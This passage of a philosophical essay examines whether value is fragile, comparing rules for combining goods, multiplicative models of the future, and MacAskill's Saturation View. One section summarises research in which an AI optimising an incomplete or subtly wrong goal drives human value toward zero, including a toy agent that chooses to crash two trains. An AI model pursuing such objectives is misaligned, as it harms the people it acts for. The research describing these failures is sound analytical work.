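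Carlson also discusses an example of Chisholm's that concerns intrinsic value. Looking at a certain painting may be slightly better than listening to a certain piece of music. But if we are also going to look at an identical painting, adding the music seems better than adding the first painting. Suppose looking at either painting is worth 10, the music is worth 9, and the music and one painting are worth 19 together. If the two paintings are worth only 15 together, rather than 20, the pair is an organic whole. Replacing the music with a duplicate painting then lowers the total from 19 to 15, so almost four fifths of the value remains despite the loss of variety. Yudkowsky's endlessly repeated experience also lacks variety, but Chisholm's example supports only the judgement that variety is worth something.

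Adding a part can also lower the value of a whole. Carlson imagines preferring porridge to eggs, but eggs with caviar to porridge with caviar. If porridge is worth 6, caviar 5 and the two together 4, the combination is organic, and taking away the caviar raises the value from 4 to 6.

Losing one ingredient can also destroy a world's value without holism, and hedonism is the simplest example. Suppose pleasure is the only good, pain is the only evil, and their values add up. Removing all experience from a happy world then reduces its value to zero. This theory makes experience essential, but not novelty.

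### Five ingredients under different rules

To see when a collapse occurs, suppose a good has five equally important ingredients, each with a score from 0, when it is absent, to 1, when there is as much of it as the good could use. One family of rules for combining the scores is

V = ((x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + x₃ʳ + x₄ʳ + x₅ʳ) ÷ 5)^(1/r)

The number r determines how well one ingredient can make up for another. When r is 1, V is the ordinary average, and a gain in one ingredient fully compensates for an equal loss in another. As r falls towards 0, V approaches the geometric mean, the fifth root of the product of the five scores. As r falls without limit, V approaches the lowest of the five scores, and no amount of the other ingredients makes up for a shortage. The plain product of the scores does not belong to this family but is useful for comparison. Every rule gives a value of 1 when all five scores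 are 1.

| Rule | One ingredient at 0, the rest at 1 | One ingredient at 0.1, the rest at 1 | All five at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (r = 1) | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| r = 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| r = 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Plain product | 0 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

At r = 0.5, each ingredient adds more value when the others are plentiful, but removing one entirely still leaves almost two thirds of the total. Even at r = 0.1, about a tenth remains, which is a very large loss but would not count as a collapse at the 1 percent threshold.

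How much value is lost also depends on the number of ingredients. At r = 0.1, removing one of two ingredients leaves about a thousandth of the value, while removing one of ten leaves about a third. So having more ingredients can make a good less vulnerable to losing any one of them, unless the rule makes every ingredient essential.

Removing an ingredient is very different from reducing it. Under the geometric mean of five ingredients, a good with none of one ingredient is worth nothing, but a good with a tenth of the usual amount keeps 63 percent of its value. The amount has to fall to one hundred-thousandth of the usual level before the good's value falls to a tenth. Under the plain product, a tenth of the ingredient leaves only a tenth of the value.

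Yudkowsky's three cases each remove something completely, so they cannot help us choose between these two rules. Someone who agrees with all his verdicts might still think that a future with a tenth as much novelty would be fairly good. To choose between the rules, we would have to consider cases of partial loss, such as a mind that repeats itself most of the time but has a new experience every century.

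All these rules treat the ingredients alike, but a rule need not do so. Suppose c is the score for consciousness and the other four scores only add to one another:

V = c × (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) ÷ 4

The total is 0 without consciousness, but 0.75 if one of the other ingredients is missing instead. A rule like this fits Yudkowsky's remark that only some losses would shatter all value. It also roughly fits Moore's account of enjoying beauty, if emotion and awareness go outside the brackets and true belief goes inside.

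### Missing from the goal or missing from the world

A powerful agent's goal might omit an ingredient even if no one intends to remove that ingredient from the world. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model an AI system that acts for a person in a world with limited resources. The person cares about several attributes of the world, but the system's reward covers only some of them. They give necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimizing any incomplete goal indefinitely makes the person's total utility arbitrarily low.

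The distinction between removing an ingredient and reducing it is less reassuring when resources are limited, because an optimizer then has a reason to take them from whatever its goal omits, and an ingredient that starts at 0.1 may not stay there. But the harm depends on how the ingredients combine and how low each can go. If the lowest possible score is 0 and value is the average of five scores, driving one ingredient to its limit removes only a fifth of the total. If one ingredient is freedom from pain, and pain can get worse without limit, total value can also fall without limit, even if it is a simple sum.

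Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that an optimizer can do great damage even if no ingredient is missing from its goal. In one of their models, developers check that an agent's valuation differs from the human one in at most a certain fraction of possible states. Unless people rate some state as perfect or all states as equal, an error about a single state is enough to let a catastrophic agent pass. An agent is catastrophic if, as it becomes more powerful, the expected human value of the result falls to the lowest value any state has.

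One example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. People value both trains going straight at 0.9, the two outcomes in which only one train turns at 0.7 and 0.4, and both trains turning at 0, because then they crash. The agent agrees about the first three outcomes but values the crash at 1, so it makes the trains crash.

This result depends little on how the values combine. One unnecessary turn lowers the value by 0.2 and the other by 0.5, so if these losses added up, both trains turning would be worth 0.2. The agent would still choose that outcome, and it would still be the worst of the four, but it would keep more than a fifth of the best outcome's value. A catastrophe as Cross and colleagues define it can therefore occur even when the loss of value is graded.

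### Multiplying five factors

In *No Easy Eutopia*, an August 2025 essay from the research organisation Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill model the value of the whole future as a product of several factors. They do this to explain how a single flaw could undo much of the appeal of an otherwise wonderful future. They suggest that a future of happy and free clones could fall far short of the ideal, as could one of very diverse and happy engineered drones.

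In their model, the value of the future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. Each factor is independent and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. In their example, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is 0.021. Raising the 0.03 to 1 would increase the product to about 0.71.

With five factors, the average score is still 0.5, but the average value of the future is 1/32, or about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others is worth 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth 0.48. In the second row of the table below, all five factors rise and fall together. In the third, they remain independent, but value is their geometric mean instead of their product.

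| Model with five factors | Average | Median | 75th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product, independent factors | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| Product, identical factors | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.995 |
| Geometric mean, independent factors | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.86 |

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future mostly great if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one. In this model they set the best feasible future at the 99.9th percentile, but elsewhere they define it as the 99.99th, which has a value of about 0.64 in this model. Under the stricter definition, only about 6 futures in 1,000 would be mostly great.

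These figures would be low even if no future lacked an ingredient altogether. In 59 percent of the model's futures every factor scores above 0.1, yet the average value of those futures is only 0.05. Most of the loss comes from multiplying several middling scores together, as when five scores of 0.5 give 0.03. Someone could therefore accept that most futures fall far short of the best one without accepting that adding a single missing ingredient would have made any of them excellent.

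The essay's model does not require realism or subjectivism. MacAskill says his language often sounds realist, but an antirealist can replace "the correct moral view" with the preferences they would have after ideal reflection.

### Why multiply?

The best support for multiplication comes from theories that already include it. Total utilitarianism, which Moorhouse and MacAskill cite, values a population at the number of lives multiplied by their average welfare. If average welfare is close to zero, an enormous population adds very little. But adding up the welfare of each life gives the same total, so the theory is also additive across people. It multiplies quantity by quality, but gives no reason to multiply happiness by autonomy or diversity.

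Their other examples are analogies. The distribution of wealth resembles the one in the model, perhaps because several factors that make people rich multiply one another. But these are causes of wealth, and wealth is mainly useful for getting other things. A farmer's harvest may depend on rain multiplied by fertilizer, but it wouldn't follow that the two combine in the same way to make anything good for its own sake.

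Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider a person whose life goes well in every respect except for chronic pain, severe depression or anxiety. They suggest that this person's wellbeing might be much closer to that of an ordinary life than to the best lives. That may well be right, but ordinary lives are worth more than almost nothing, so the example suggests a large, graded loss. Depression also makes it harder to enjoy friends, work and food. The person therefore lacks several good things, and adding up these separate losses could explain much of the total loss.

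Most of these judgements support only a weaker claim than the product rule, that a shortage in one respect matters more when everything else is going well. This is also true under the rule with r = 0.5. To support the product rule itself, we would need to show that halving any one ingredient halves the value of the whole, whatever the levels of the others.

The model also gives no rule for counting factors. If we divide autonomy into political freedom and personal freedom, and treat these as independent factors too, we have six factors instead of five, and the average future is worth 1/64 instead of 1/32, even though only our description of the future has changed. The essay lists many possible mistakes about digital beings, population size, inequality and the nature of wellbeing, but a particular moral theory may treat some of these as unimportant. A hedonist, for example, will not value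 a happy future less for having too little diversity. We therefore need to know which moral theory is true before we can know how many factors to multiply.

### Whether the factors vary independently

If value is the product of its ingredients, reducing one of them to zero makes the total zero, whether or not the ingredients are independent. Independence does affect how likely a future is to do badly on at least one ingredient, and therefore how likely a poor future is.

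In a later essay in the series, MacAskill notes that if all five factors always have the same score, the average future is worth 1/6 instead of 1/32, even though the average score on each factor is still 0.5. The chance of a mostly great future rises from less than 1 percent to about 13 percent. He concludes, uncomfortably, that it could be better for one person to make all the important decisions, even if that person did slightly worse on each, because they would have a chance of getting everything right. He adds that the record of centralized power is terrible and that the argument needs careful handling.

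We have ordinary reasons to expect some correlation. A society that reasons well about how to treat animals will probably reason well about how to treat digital beings. One commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, imagines worlds in which better knowledge, bargaining and wealth lead people to get things right systematically. The commenter also thinks that if the future depends on very many separate factors, fixing one will still leave it a tiny fraction as good as it could be. The reply was that this is probably true with a hundred factors but perhaps not with five.

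Factors could also compete. For example, a future in which groups live in very different ways might score well on diversity and badly on equality. The average product of two factors is 1/4 if they are independent, 1/3 if they always have the same score, and only 1/6 if one always equals 1 minus the other. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume independence to keep the model simple, and their essay gives no evidence about how closely the factors are related.

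### Rankings and amounts

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of the numbers multiplied:

log(x₁ × x₂ × x₃ × x₄ × x₅) = log x₁ + log x₂ + log x₃ + log x₄ + log x₅

As long as every score is above zero, the sum on the right ranks futures in the same order as the product. The geometric mean also ranks them in that order, but the average future in the model is worth 0.03 when value is the product and 0.40 when it is the geometric mean. We cannot determine from the ranking which figure is right, so the claim that value would fall to almost nothing requires a scale that measures how much value each future has.

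We can turn one rule into the other by replacing each ingredient's score with its fifth root, because the product of the new scores is the geometric mean of the old ones. A score of 0.1 for diversity therefore means little until we say what makes a future one tenth as diverse.

Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *Is value additive?* that separability is the important requirement and addition is only a convenient way to represent it. Value is separable if a change in one component that improves one state would also improve every other state in which we could make the same change. Schwarz notes that we could use another operation if we rescaled the components. He thinks that if a change sometimes helps and sometimes harms, we have probably overlooked a component that matters.

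A product is separable while all its factors are above zero, because raising any one of them always raises the total. But if everything else is multiplied by consciousness and consciousness is at zero, improving another ingredient makes no difference. The sum above is also undefined in that case, because zero has no logarithm. Someone who wants to keep separability can therefore use this product to say that a future without some ingredient would be worth *almost* nothing, as long as that ingredient's score stays above zero, but not that it would be worth exactly nothing.

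Moore's own principle has a similar difficulty with amounts. Carlson argues that, according to modern measurement theory, adding values is meaningful only if every whole is worth the sum of its parts. The claim that there are organic unities in Moore's sense is therefore false if values can be meaningfully added, and meaningless if they can't. In his example, two things and their combination can be given the values 3, 2 and 5, or the values 4, 3 and 5, and both sets correctly represent how the things compare. The whole equals the sum of its parts in the first set but not in the second, so there is no answer to whether it *really* equals the sum.

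Carlson suggests defining organic unities through comparisons alone. Additive values must satisfy monotonicity: a is better than b if and only if a together with c is better than b together with c. Chisholm's example violates this condition, because looking at a painting is better than hearing a piece of music, but looking at two identical paintings is worse than looking at one and hearing the music. Comparisons alone cannot define a collapse in value, because they can establish only that a future without novelty is worse, not whether it is slightly worse or nearly worthless.

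Moorhouse and MacAskill measure a future's value by comparing it with gambles. They assign the best feasible future a value of 1 and extinction a value of 0. A future is worth 0.1 if having it for certain is exactly as good as a 10 percent chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise. This scale gives the difference between the rules a definite meaning. Suppose a future has only a tenth of the ideal diversity but lacks nothing else. If it is as good as a 10 percent chance of the same future with full diversity, the product gives the right value for this case. If it is as good as a 63 percent chance, the geometric mean does.

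A realist can use the method by asking which gamble is better rather than which one people would choose. It may also help with Carlson's objection, because the numbers come from comparing gambles rather than adding parts. But the method requires that any two prospects be comparable, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call a very substantive assumption. Someone who thinks there is no fact about how a future of art compares with a future of science cannot always calculate a ratio.

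### Where zero lies

Even if we can compare differences in value, we need a non-arbitrary zero to say that a future is worth almost nothing. Suppose a future is worth 100 and would be worth 40 without novelty. If we subtract 39.5 from every value, the figures become 60.5 and 0.5. The difference is still 60, but losing novelty now leaves less than 1 percent of the value instead of 40 percent. Without some reason to put zero in one place, there is no fact about whether the loss is graded or a collapse. Moore's formula has the same problem, because moving the zero can change whether the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts.

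Moorhouse and MacAskill assign zero value to extinction, which they define as an outcome where no people remain and no morally valuable successor replaces them. A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* objects that extinction has no single value, because people might die out violently and painfully or disappear gently after a million pleasant years. The reply accepts that they should at least have specified near-term extinction, and that an exact zero would need a much more specific outcome.

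Extinction is a convenient zero point because we can compare gambles involving it, but a realist may instead set zero at the value of a state with nothing good or bad in it. These zeros can differ, since a world after human extinction could be bad if wild animals survive us and suffer greatly, and Moore in 1903 would have thought it good if it was beautiful. A future could therefore be better than extinction but have no intrinsic value, or have intrinsic value but be no better than extinction. We have to use the same zero for the future with the ingredient and the future without it.

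*No Easy Eutopia* also compares futures with the best feasible future, which may be far better than anything we would ordinarily call wonderful. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one of the essay's authors warns that a future worth only a hundred-thousandth as much need not be barren or neutral. Our own world with all harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible. Such a world might contain every ingredient in full and fall short because it is small, which is different from losing an essential ingredient. To test whether novelty is essential, we should compare a future that has it with an otherwise similar one that lacks it, leaving aside how the values of many lives combine.

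*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* raises another objection, that scores between 0 and 1 leave out futures that would be worse than nothing, such as ones in which people spread suffering wildlife through space or treat digital beings cruelly. Allowing negative scores would not fix this, because two scores of −0.5 multiply to +0.25, so a second terrible failure would turn a bad future into a good one. One alternative is to multiply the ingredients of the good things and then subtract the bad things. A future that lost an essential ingredient would then have no goods to offset its evils, and its total value could be well below zero.

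### "Any single defect"

Moore's principle only rejects the assumption that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts, so it leaves all these possibilities open. An older scholastic maxim seems to go much further, because it requires a complete cause for good and counts any single defect as enough to make a thing bad. If the maxim applied to the value of futures, every ingredient would be essential.

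Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, quotes the maxim from Dionysius when discussing human actions in the *Summa Theologiae* (I-II, question 18, article 4). For Aquinas, an action has some goodness just by existing as an action, and it can also be good in its object, its circumstances and its purpose. Someone may give money to the poor out of vanity, or steal in order to give to them. Aquinas thinks each of these actions is good in some respects, but that an action is not good without qualification unless it is good in all four.

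The maxim is a test of whether an action is good, not a measure of how much value a defective one retains. Similarly, a student who must pass all five papers in an examination fails it by failing one, but still knows more than a student who failed all five. According to Aquinas, a person who gives out of vanity acts badly, yet the poor have as much to eat as if the motive had been pure. So an action can fail to be good while most of the good in its result remains.

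Aquinas's general account of how evil affects good things is much closer to one of graded loss. According to the Catholic Treasury Network's summary of question 48 of the *Summa*'s first part, evil destroys the good it negates and no other. Sickness, for example, destroys health but not the possibility of recovery.

The maxim also needs a standard of completeness. For Aquinas, a defect is the absence of something that ought to be there, so blindness is a defect in a person but not in a stone. To call a future without novelty defective in this sense, we would first have to show that a future ought to contain novelty. Even then, we would know only that it lacked something, not that the rest of it was worth almost nothing.

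## From a single good state to the value of a whole future

Moore's examples are mostly single states of mind, such as one person's enjoyment of a painting. The fragility thesis is about whole futures, which might contain countless states of mind. Even if Moore is right that a viewer who feels nothing has almost nothing of value, we still need to know how individual states of mind affect the value of the world that contains them.

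### How widely the ingredient has to be missing

Suppose the value of a world is the sum of the values of its separate states, and a future contains a trillion states worth 100 each. If one state loses its emotion and its value falls to 1, the future loses 99 out of a hundred trillion. The future is still almost exactly as good as before, even though that state has lost nearly all its value.

More generally, if a fraction f of the states lose the ingredient, and each of those keeps a fraction k of its value, the share of the future's value that remains is

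1 − f × (1 − k)

If k is 0.01, losing the ingredient in half the states leaves 50.5 percent of the value, and losing it in 99 percent of them leaves about 2 percent. The value falls to 1 percent only if every state lacks the ingredient.

So a philosopher who thinks a world's value is the sum of the values of its parts can argue from the collapse in value of single states to the collapse in value of a whole future only by assuming that the ingredient will be missing nearly everywhere. In human history so far this would have been a strange assumption, because people differ and some would have kept the ingredient. It is less strange if most future minds are digital, a possibility William MacAskill discusses in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft of work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. A civilization could search for the design that produces the most welfare from given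 resources and then copy it perfectly, as often as it liked, so if the design lacked the ingredient, every copy would lack it too.

This assumption does not help with Yudkowsky's example of a mind without boredom, because each experience it replays may lack nothing of value. To condemn that future, we also have to value how its states relate to one another.

### Collections and complex unities

Brännmark (2017), in *Good-making and organic unity*, distinguishes two kinds of valuable whole, collections and complex unities. In a complex unity, some parts may be valuable without adding their value to the whole. A shelf of novels is roughly a collection, since replacing a dull book with a good one improves the shelf. A single novel is more like a complex unity, since a comic scene can be excellent and still add nothing to the book, for example if the book already has five like it.

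Each replay of an excellent state makes a future better if that future is a collection of states, but it can contribute almost nothing if the future is a complex unity.

Moore's principle leaves open which kind of whole a future is. A civilization whose generations remember and build on one another forms something like a single story, while galaxies that never exchange a signal seem more like separate books. A future could also consist of many separate civilizations, each a complex unity, whose values simply add up.

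The population of one galaxy could exist without the population of another, so Brown's condition for additivity to matter is easier to meet here than in Moore's examples. Whether the values of populations add up is therefore a substantive question, and anyone who denies that they do needs another account of how they combine.

### Variety and Homogeneity

MacAskill and Tarsney start by comparing two worlds. In Variety, a vast number of people lead very good lives, nearly all different from one another, and the best lives are only modestly better than the worst. Homogeneity has the same number of people, but each is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety, with the same life history. MacAskill thinks Variety is better.

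Most theories of the value of populations imply the opposite, for a simple reason:

1. Start with Variety and raise everyone's welfare to the level of the best-off person. Some people gain and nobody loses, so the new world is better than Variety.
2. The new world and Homogeneity have the same number of people at each level of welfare. If nothing else matters, they are equally good.
3. So Homogeneity is better than Variety.

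MacAskill accepts the principles behind the first two steps only where the kinds of life stay the same.

One of his reasons for preferring Variety is that few people offered an extremely long life would choose to relive their best possible moment over and over, even if they were guaranteed never to feel bored. If variety is good within a life, he asks, why not across lives? He also thinks that Michelangelo's *David* had more value than any replica of it, and that reaching the South Pole for the first time was a greater achievement than reaching it for the thousandth. He grants that variety is often useful, and that people who are unsure what is good should try several things, but he doesn't think these facts fully explain the preference.

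A commenter on *The Saturation View*, MacAskill's shorter post on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks the preference comes from counting boredom twice, since the welfare figures already include it. That may be true of many readers. MacAskill reports that some people never shared the preference, and he accepts that his theory will probably not persuade them.

### How value saturates

The Saturation View begins with the space of all possible types of experience. A type includes such things as whether the experience is joy or awe, how complex it is, which senses it involves and what it represents. It does not include how good the experience is for the person having it. Similar types are close together in the space.

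Each experience adds intensity at its own type and, to a lesser extent, at types within a limited distance. The positive intensity at a point s is

I⁺(s) = the sum of uᵢ × σ(tᵢ, s) over all experiences with positive welfare

Here uᵢ is the welfare of an experience and tᵢ is its type. The number σ is 1 at the experience's own type and falls to 0 at the edge of its reach. Negative experiences produce a negative intensity I⁻ in the same way. A function φ then converts intensity into a number between 0 and 1, with each further unit of intensity adding less than the one before. In the default version, the value of a world is

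V = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) dμ(s) − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) dμ(s)

C(s) is the most that the point s can contribute, and μ measures the sizes of regions. MacAskill compares the space to a colour wheel under many small lamps. Every experience sends current to the lamps over its own part of the wheel, but extra current brightens that part less and less, and the brightness never exceeds a limit.

Because the theory's units are experiences and not whole lives, it makes no difference whether one mind replays a moment a billion times or a billion minds have it once each. The theory therefore treats Yudkowsky's future without boredom the same way as a future full of copies.

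The Forethought draft includes a toy version with nine types in a three-by-three grid, where φ(x) = x ÷ (x + 1) and every cell can contribute at most 1. The central type is for experiences that are barely good or bad. An experience of any other type spreads its welfare equally over its own cell and all the cells it touches, including diagonally. A type in the middle of one side covers six cells, so an experience of that type with welfare 6 adds an intensity of 1 to each of them. If we keep adding copies, the value of the world grows like this:

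| Copies | Intensity in each of the six cells | Value of the world | Added by the last copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.45 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.94 | 0.0006 |

The value of a world of copies never reaches 6, however many copies there are, while a varied world can approach 9. Eight experiences with welfare 6 are worth 7.45 if there is one of each of the eight outer types. If all eight are copies of the same side type, they are worth 5.33, and raising the welfare of every copy to 7 increases that only to 5.42. In the toy version, a world without variety is worse even if everyone in it is better off, but it keeps more than 70 percent of the varied world's value.

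### A cap or a collapse

The toy grid has only nine cells, and a single type covers up to two thirds of them. The full theory requires only that a single type always falls short of the total possible value by some fixed amount. That amount could be small, so a future of endless repetition could achieve 99 percent of the total.

MacAskill prefers a stronger assumption, tiny reach, on which any one type covers only a tiny share of the space. He prefers it because coming close to the best possible world would intuitively take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience.

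Suppose there are a million types, reach is too small for any of them to affect another, and each can contribute at most 1. φ is the same as before, and every life adds an intensity of 0.001 to its own type.

| Number of lives | Value if all are one type | Value if spread evenly over types | Share that remains without variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0099 | 0.0100 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50% |
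| 1 million | 1.00 | 999 | 0.1% |
| 1 billion | 1.00 | 500,000 | 0.0002% |

Variety makes hardly any difference in a small world, but in a very large one its absence counts as a collapse by the ratio used earlier, because the repetitive world has far less than 1 percent of the varied world's value. That share shrinks only because the varied world keeps improving. The values in the second column never fall, so repetition limits how valuable the world can become without destroying any of the value already there. In the product model, which multiplies the other goods by a score for novelty, a score of zero would make even the first thousand lives worthless.

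The limit may also be very high. MacAskill prefers versions of the theory in which copies add almost their full value until there are enormous numbers of them. He suggests it might take trillions of trillions of trillions of copies to get halfway to the limit for one type. With the φ used here, the limit would then equal about 10³⁶ lives at full value, while fewer than 10¹⁰ people are alive today. A universe that replayed one perfect experience forever could therefore be a negligible fraction as good as the best possible future and still be vastly better than everything that has happened so far. The Saturation View supports Yudkowsky's verdict when the repetitive future is compared with what we might have had, but it does not make that future nearly worthless by ordinary standards.

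Trivial differences do not help a future escape the ceiling. In *The Saturation View*, a later reply to commenters, MacAskill contrasts his theory with the idea that two identical experiences are one experience. On that idea, an exact copy adds nothing, but a copy in which a background object is a different shade adds its full value, so the best future would consist of a huge number of almost identical lives. On the Saturation View, exact copies and near-copies both add almost as much as the original at first, then less and less as they accumulate. This fits Yudkowsky's remark that changing the colour of the pixels would not make a video game level new.

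MacAskill connects the theory to *Value is Fragile*. He says that if the theory is roughly right, an ideal future is a very narrow target. Even a future of joyful and highly diverse lives might achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all those lives were human in origin or inspiration, with no alien or AI-like forms. This is in tension with Yudkowsky's supply claim, that only a mind with goals descended from ours will produce what matters. People who cared only about human kinds of life would leave out most of the possible kinds, and some other kind of mind might create some of the kinds they left out.

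How much a world loses without variety depends heavily on how far each type reaches, and it is unclear what determines this. MacAskill says we can treat types, distances and reach as mathematical tools for producing plausible verdicts, and he leaves open whether an independent notion of similarity could ground them. He also assumes that barely good experiences can fill only a limited part of the space. He does this to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, Derek Parfit's name for the claim that enough lives barely worth living would be better than any given number of excellent ones. A commenter on *The Saturation View* calls the assumption an ad hoc patch and finds it just as plausible that such lives come in more varieties than excellent ones. The assumption of tiny reach is open to a similar complaint, because its main support is the judgement that the best future would be immensely diverse, and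 anyone who doubts that judgement has little reason to accept it.

### Better for no one

Elliott Thornley, another critic, thinks Homogeneity is obviously better than Variety. Moving from Homogeneity to Variety would make some particular person's life worse without making anyone else's better. In his comment on Forethought's newsletter, he asks what we could say to the person we had harmed. We could point out that the universe is now more varied, but "absolutely no one benefits from this variety". He cites Nick Bostrom's remark in *Deep Utopia* that we should ask how good a utopia is to live in, not how interesting it is to look at.

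MacAskill replies that his claim is about "the pattern of value in the world", and that he never said each person in Variety is better off. He says that ruling out all such claims from the start would also rule out the view that art, knowledge or the natural environment has value beyond what it does for anyone's welfare. He adds that a person who chooses a varied life also makes some moments of it worse than they could have been, but that this gives no grounds for complaint because the life as a whole is richer.

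Critics of the appeal to patterns reply that a pattern across lives need not benefit anyone. Suppose the people of two islands never learn of each other. Those on one island devote themselves to music and those on the other to sailing, and everyone is equally well off. If the sailors had been musicians too, with no change in anyone's welfare, nobody's life would have been worse. The critics argue that the varied world could look better only to someone who saw both islands, and nobody does, so sacrificing people's welfare for the pattern would serve only an imaginary spectator.

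A defender can answer that nobody experiences the total welfare of a population either. The critic will say that a total includes only things that somebody feels, whereas under the Saturation View one person's joy counts for less because it resembles the joys of strangers. Equality is a harder case for the critic. Anyone who thinks it better for the two islands to be equally well off than for one to be much richer, even though the islanders will never know, already cares about a pattern that no one experiences.

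Thornley's objection is strongest against people who think that something can make a world better only if it is better for somebody. Moore did not think this. He judged wholes by what they contain, and even after he came to believe that every good thing involves consciousness, he did not require anyone to be conscious of the whole. A follower of Moore can therefore accept that the variety benefits no one, but must also accept that some people have to be worse off for its sake.

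MacAskill's analogy with a single life gives him less support. Someone who chooses a varied life over a repetitive one gives up some perfect moments but also gets the better life. When the moments belong to strangers, no one both makes the sacrifice and receives the benefit. MacAskill suggests, partly as a poetic thought, that morally speaking we may all be living one life. The Forethought draft has a more careful version, which draws on Parfit's view that what matters in survival is psychological continuity and connectedness with the right kind of cause. If we drop the causal requirement, a person has this relation even to very similar lives in distant galaxies, which might then count to some degree as parts of the same life. Few people who share Thornley's worry are likely to accept that.

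Other readers think variety matters because of what it does for individuals. One commenter on Forethought's newsletter points out that if everyone in Homogeneity is an exact copy of one person from Variety, the friends and lovers that person remembers do not exist, so all those relationships are illusions. Without the illusions, we no longer have any reason to expect such happy lives, because nobody ever meets anyone different.

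A reader of MacAskill's reply similarly argues that if good relationships require people who differ from each other, we could not fill the universe with copies of one person, but we could fill it with copies of a whole community. The reader does not find it obvious that a universe of repeated, improved Earths would be worse than a more diverse one. On this view, a community is a complex unity and the universe is a collection of communities, so replaying an entire civilization might lose nothing, even though replaying a single moment forever would lose a great deal.

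### When suffering saturates

The hardest cases for the Saturation View are worlds with a great deal of suffering. MacAskill considers leaving negative experiences outside the theory, so that every torture counts in full however many others there are. Only the value of good experiences would then be limited, so enough suffering would outweigh even the fullest and most varied collection of joys. The theory would also imply that a guaranteed universe of enormous suffering is better than a near-certain utopia with a minuscule chance of suffering on a sufficiently larger scale. MacAskill proposed the theory partly to avoid implications of this sort.

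The other possibility is that suffering saturates too. In support of this, MacAskill has a weak intuition that a hell in which everyone suffers a different torture is worse than one in which everyone suffers the same torture. But saturation leads to what he calls the cheap suffering problem. Suppose one type of torture has a limit of 1 and the φ used above, and each torture adds an intensity of 1. After a thousand of them, the badness is 1000/1001. However many more tortures of this type follow, together they add less than 1/1001. One barely pleasant experience of an entirely new type, adding an intensity of 0.001, is worth exactly 1/1001. So adding a million more tortures of the same type along with that one pleasant experience would improve the world.

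A commenter on *The Saturation View* objects that similar tortures in the past don't make a torture any less bad for its victim. MacAskill considers his theory's treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against it. He replies that any theory that combines a lower limit on badness with maximizing expected value has similar trouble. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be empty or to already contain enormous suffering. An act would add one barely good life in the first case and a trillion lives of suffering in the second. If the second universe is close enough to the limit, the theory implies that we should do it.

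He hopes to make such cases rare by setting the limit astronomically high. He also suggests that all bad experiences might belong to a single type, so that varied tortures would be no worse than uniform ones. This would not solve the main problem and might make it worse, because every kind of suffering would then count towards the same limit.

The same problem arises in a milder form for good experiences. A reader of Forethought's newsletter says that on this theory it could be better to give one person the first M&M ever eaten than to give perfect bliss to any number of people, if that kind of bliss is already common enough.

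### A large background population

Theories that do not treat a world's value as a sum over separate lives can still have the same practical implications as theories that do. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove this for a wide range of theories, if the background population is large enough. The background population is everyone whose existence doesn't depend on our choices, including past people and animals and any distant aliens.

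Average utilitarianism, on which the value of a world is the average welfare of everyone in it, shows how this works. Suppose ten billion people have welfare 1. We can either raise them all to 2, or leave them as they are and create a hundred billion more people with welfare 1.5. Now add ten billion other people, unaffected by our choice, whose average welfare is 0.

| Choice | Average with no background | Average with the background |
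|---|---|---|
| Raise the ten billion to 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Create a hundred billion people at 1.5 | 1.45 | 1.33 |

The background reverses the ranking, although our choice affects nobody in it. If a background Z has average welfare c, adding a population X changes the overall average by

(total welfare of X − c × size of X) ÷ (size of X + size of Z)

When Z is enormous, the denominator is almost the same for every option, so the numerator determines the ranking. The numerator is a sum in which each life counts for its welfare minus c. Average utilitarianism therefore comes to agree with critical-level utilitarianism, an additive theory on which a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above c. In the example, the ranking changes once the background exceeds about 4.3 billion.

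How large the background has to be depends on the options. Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for theories on which extra lives matter less as a population grows, and for many theories that penalize inequality. For theories that penalize inequality, the background must keep the same distribution of welfare as it grows, and the measure of inequality must vary smoothly. All the worlds have to be finite. One exception is a theory that gives rapidly shrinking weight to better-off people. As the background grows, this theory comes to agree with one that gives the worst-off absolute priority, and an ordinary sum of numbers cannot represent that priority.

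The background in our own universe is probably large. Tarsney and Thomas conservatively estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs. They calculate how much average welfare ten billion present people should give up, per unit of probability, to lower the risk of a catastrophe that would prevent 10¹⁷ future lives. They assume an even chance of catastrophe and average welfare of 0 in the background, 1 today and 2 in the future. Under average utilitarianism, the figure is about 2 with no background, 4,000 with a background of 10¹³, and nearly 20 million with one of 10²⁰. Under the additive theory, it is 20 million in every case.

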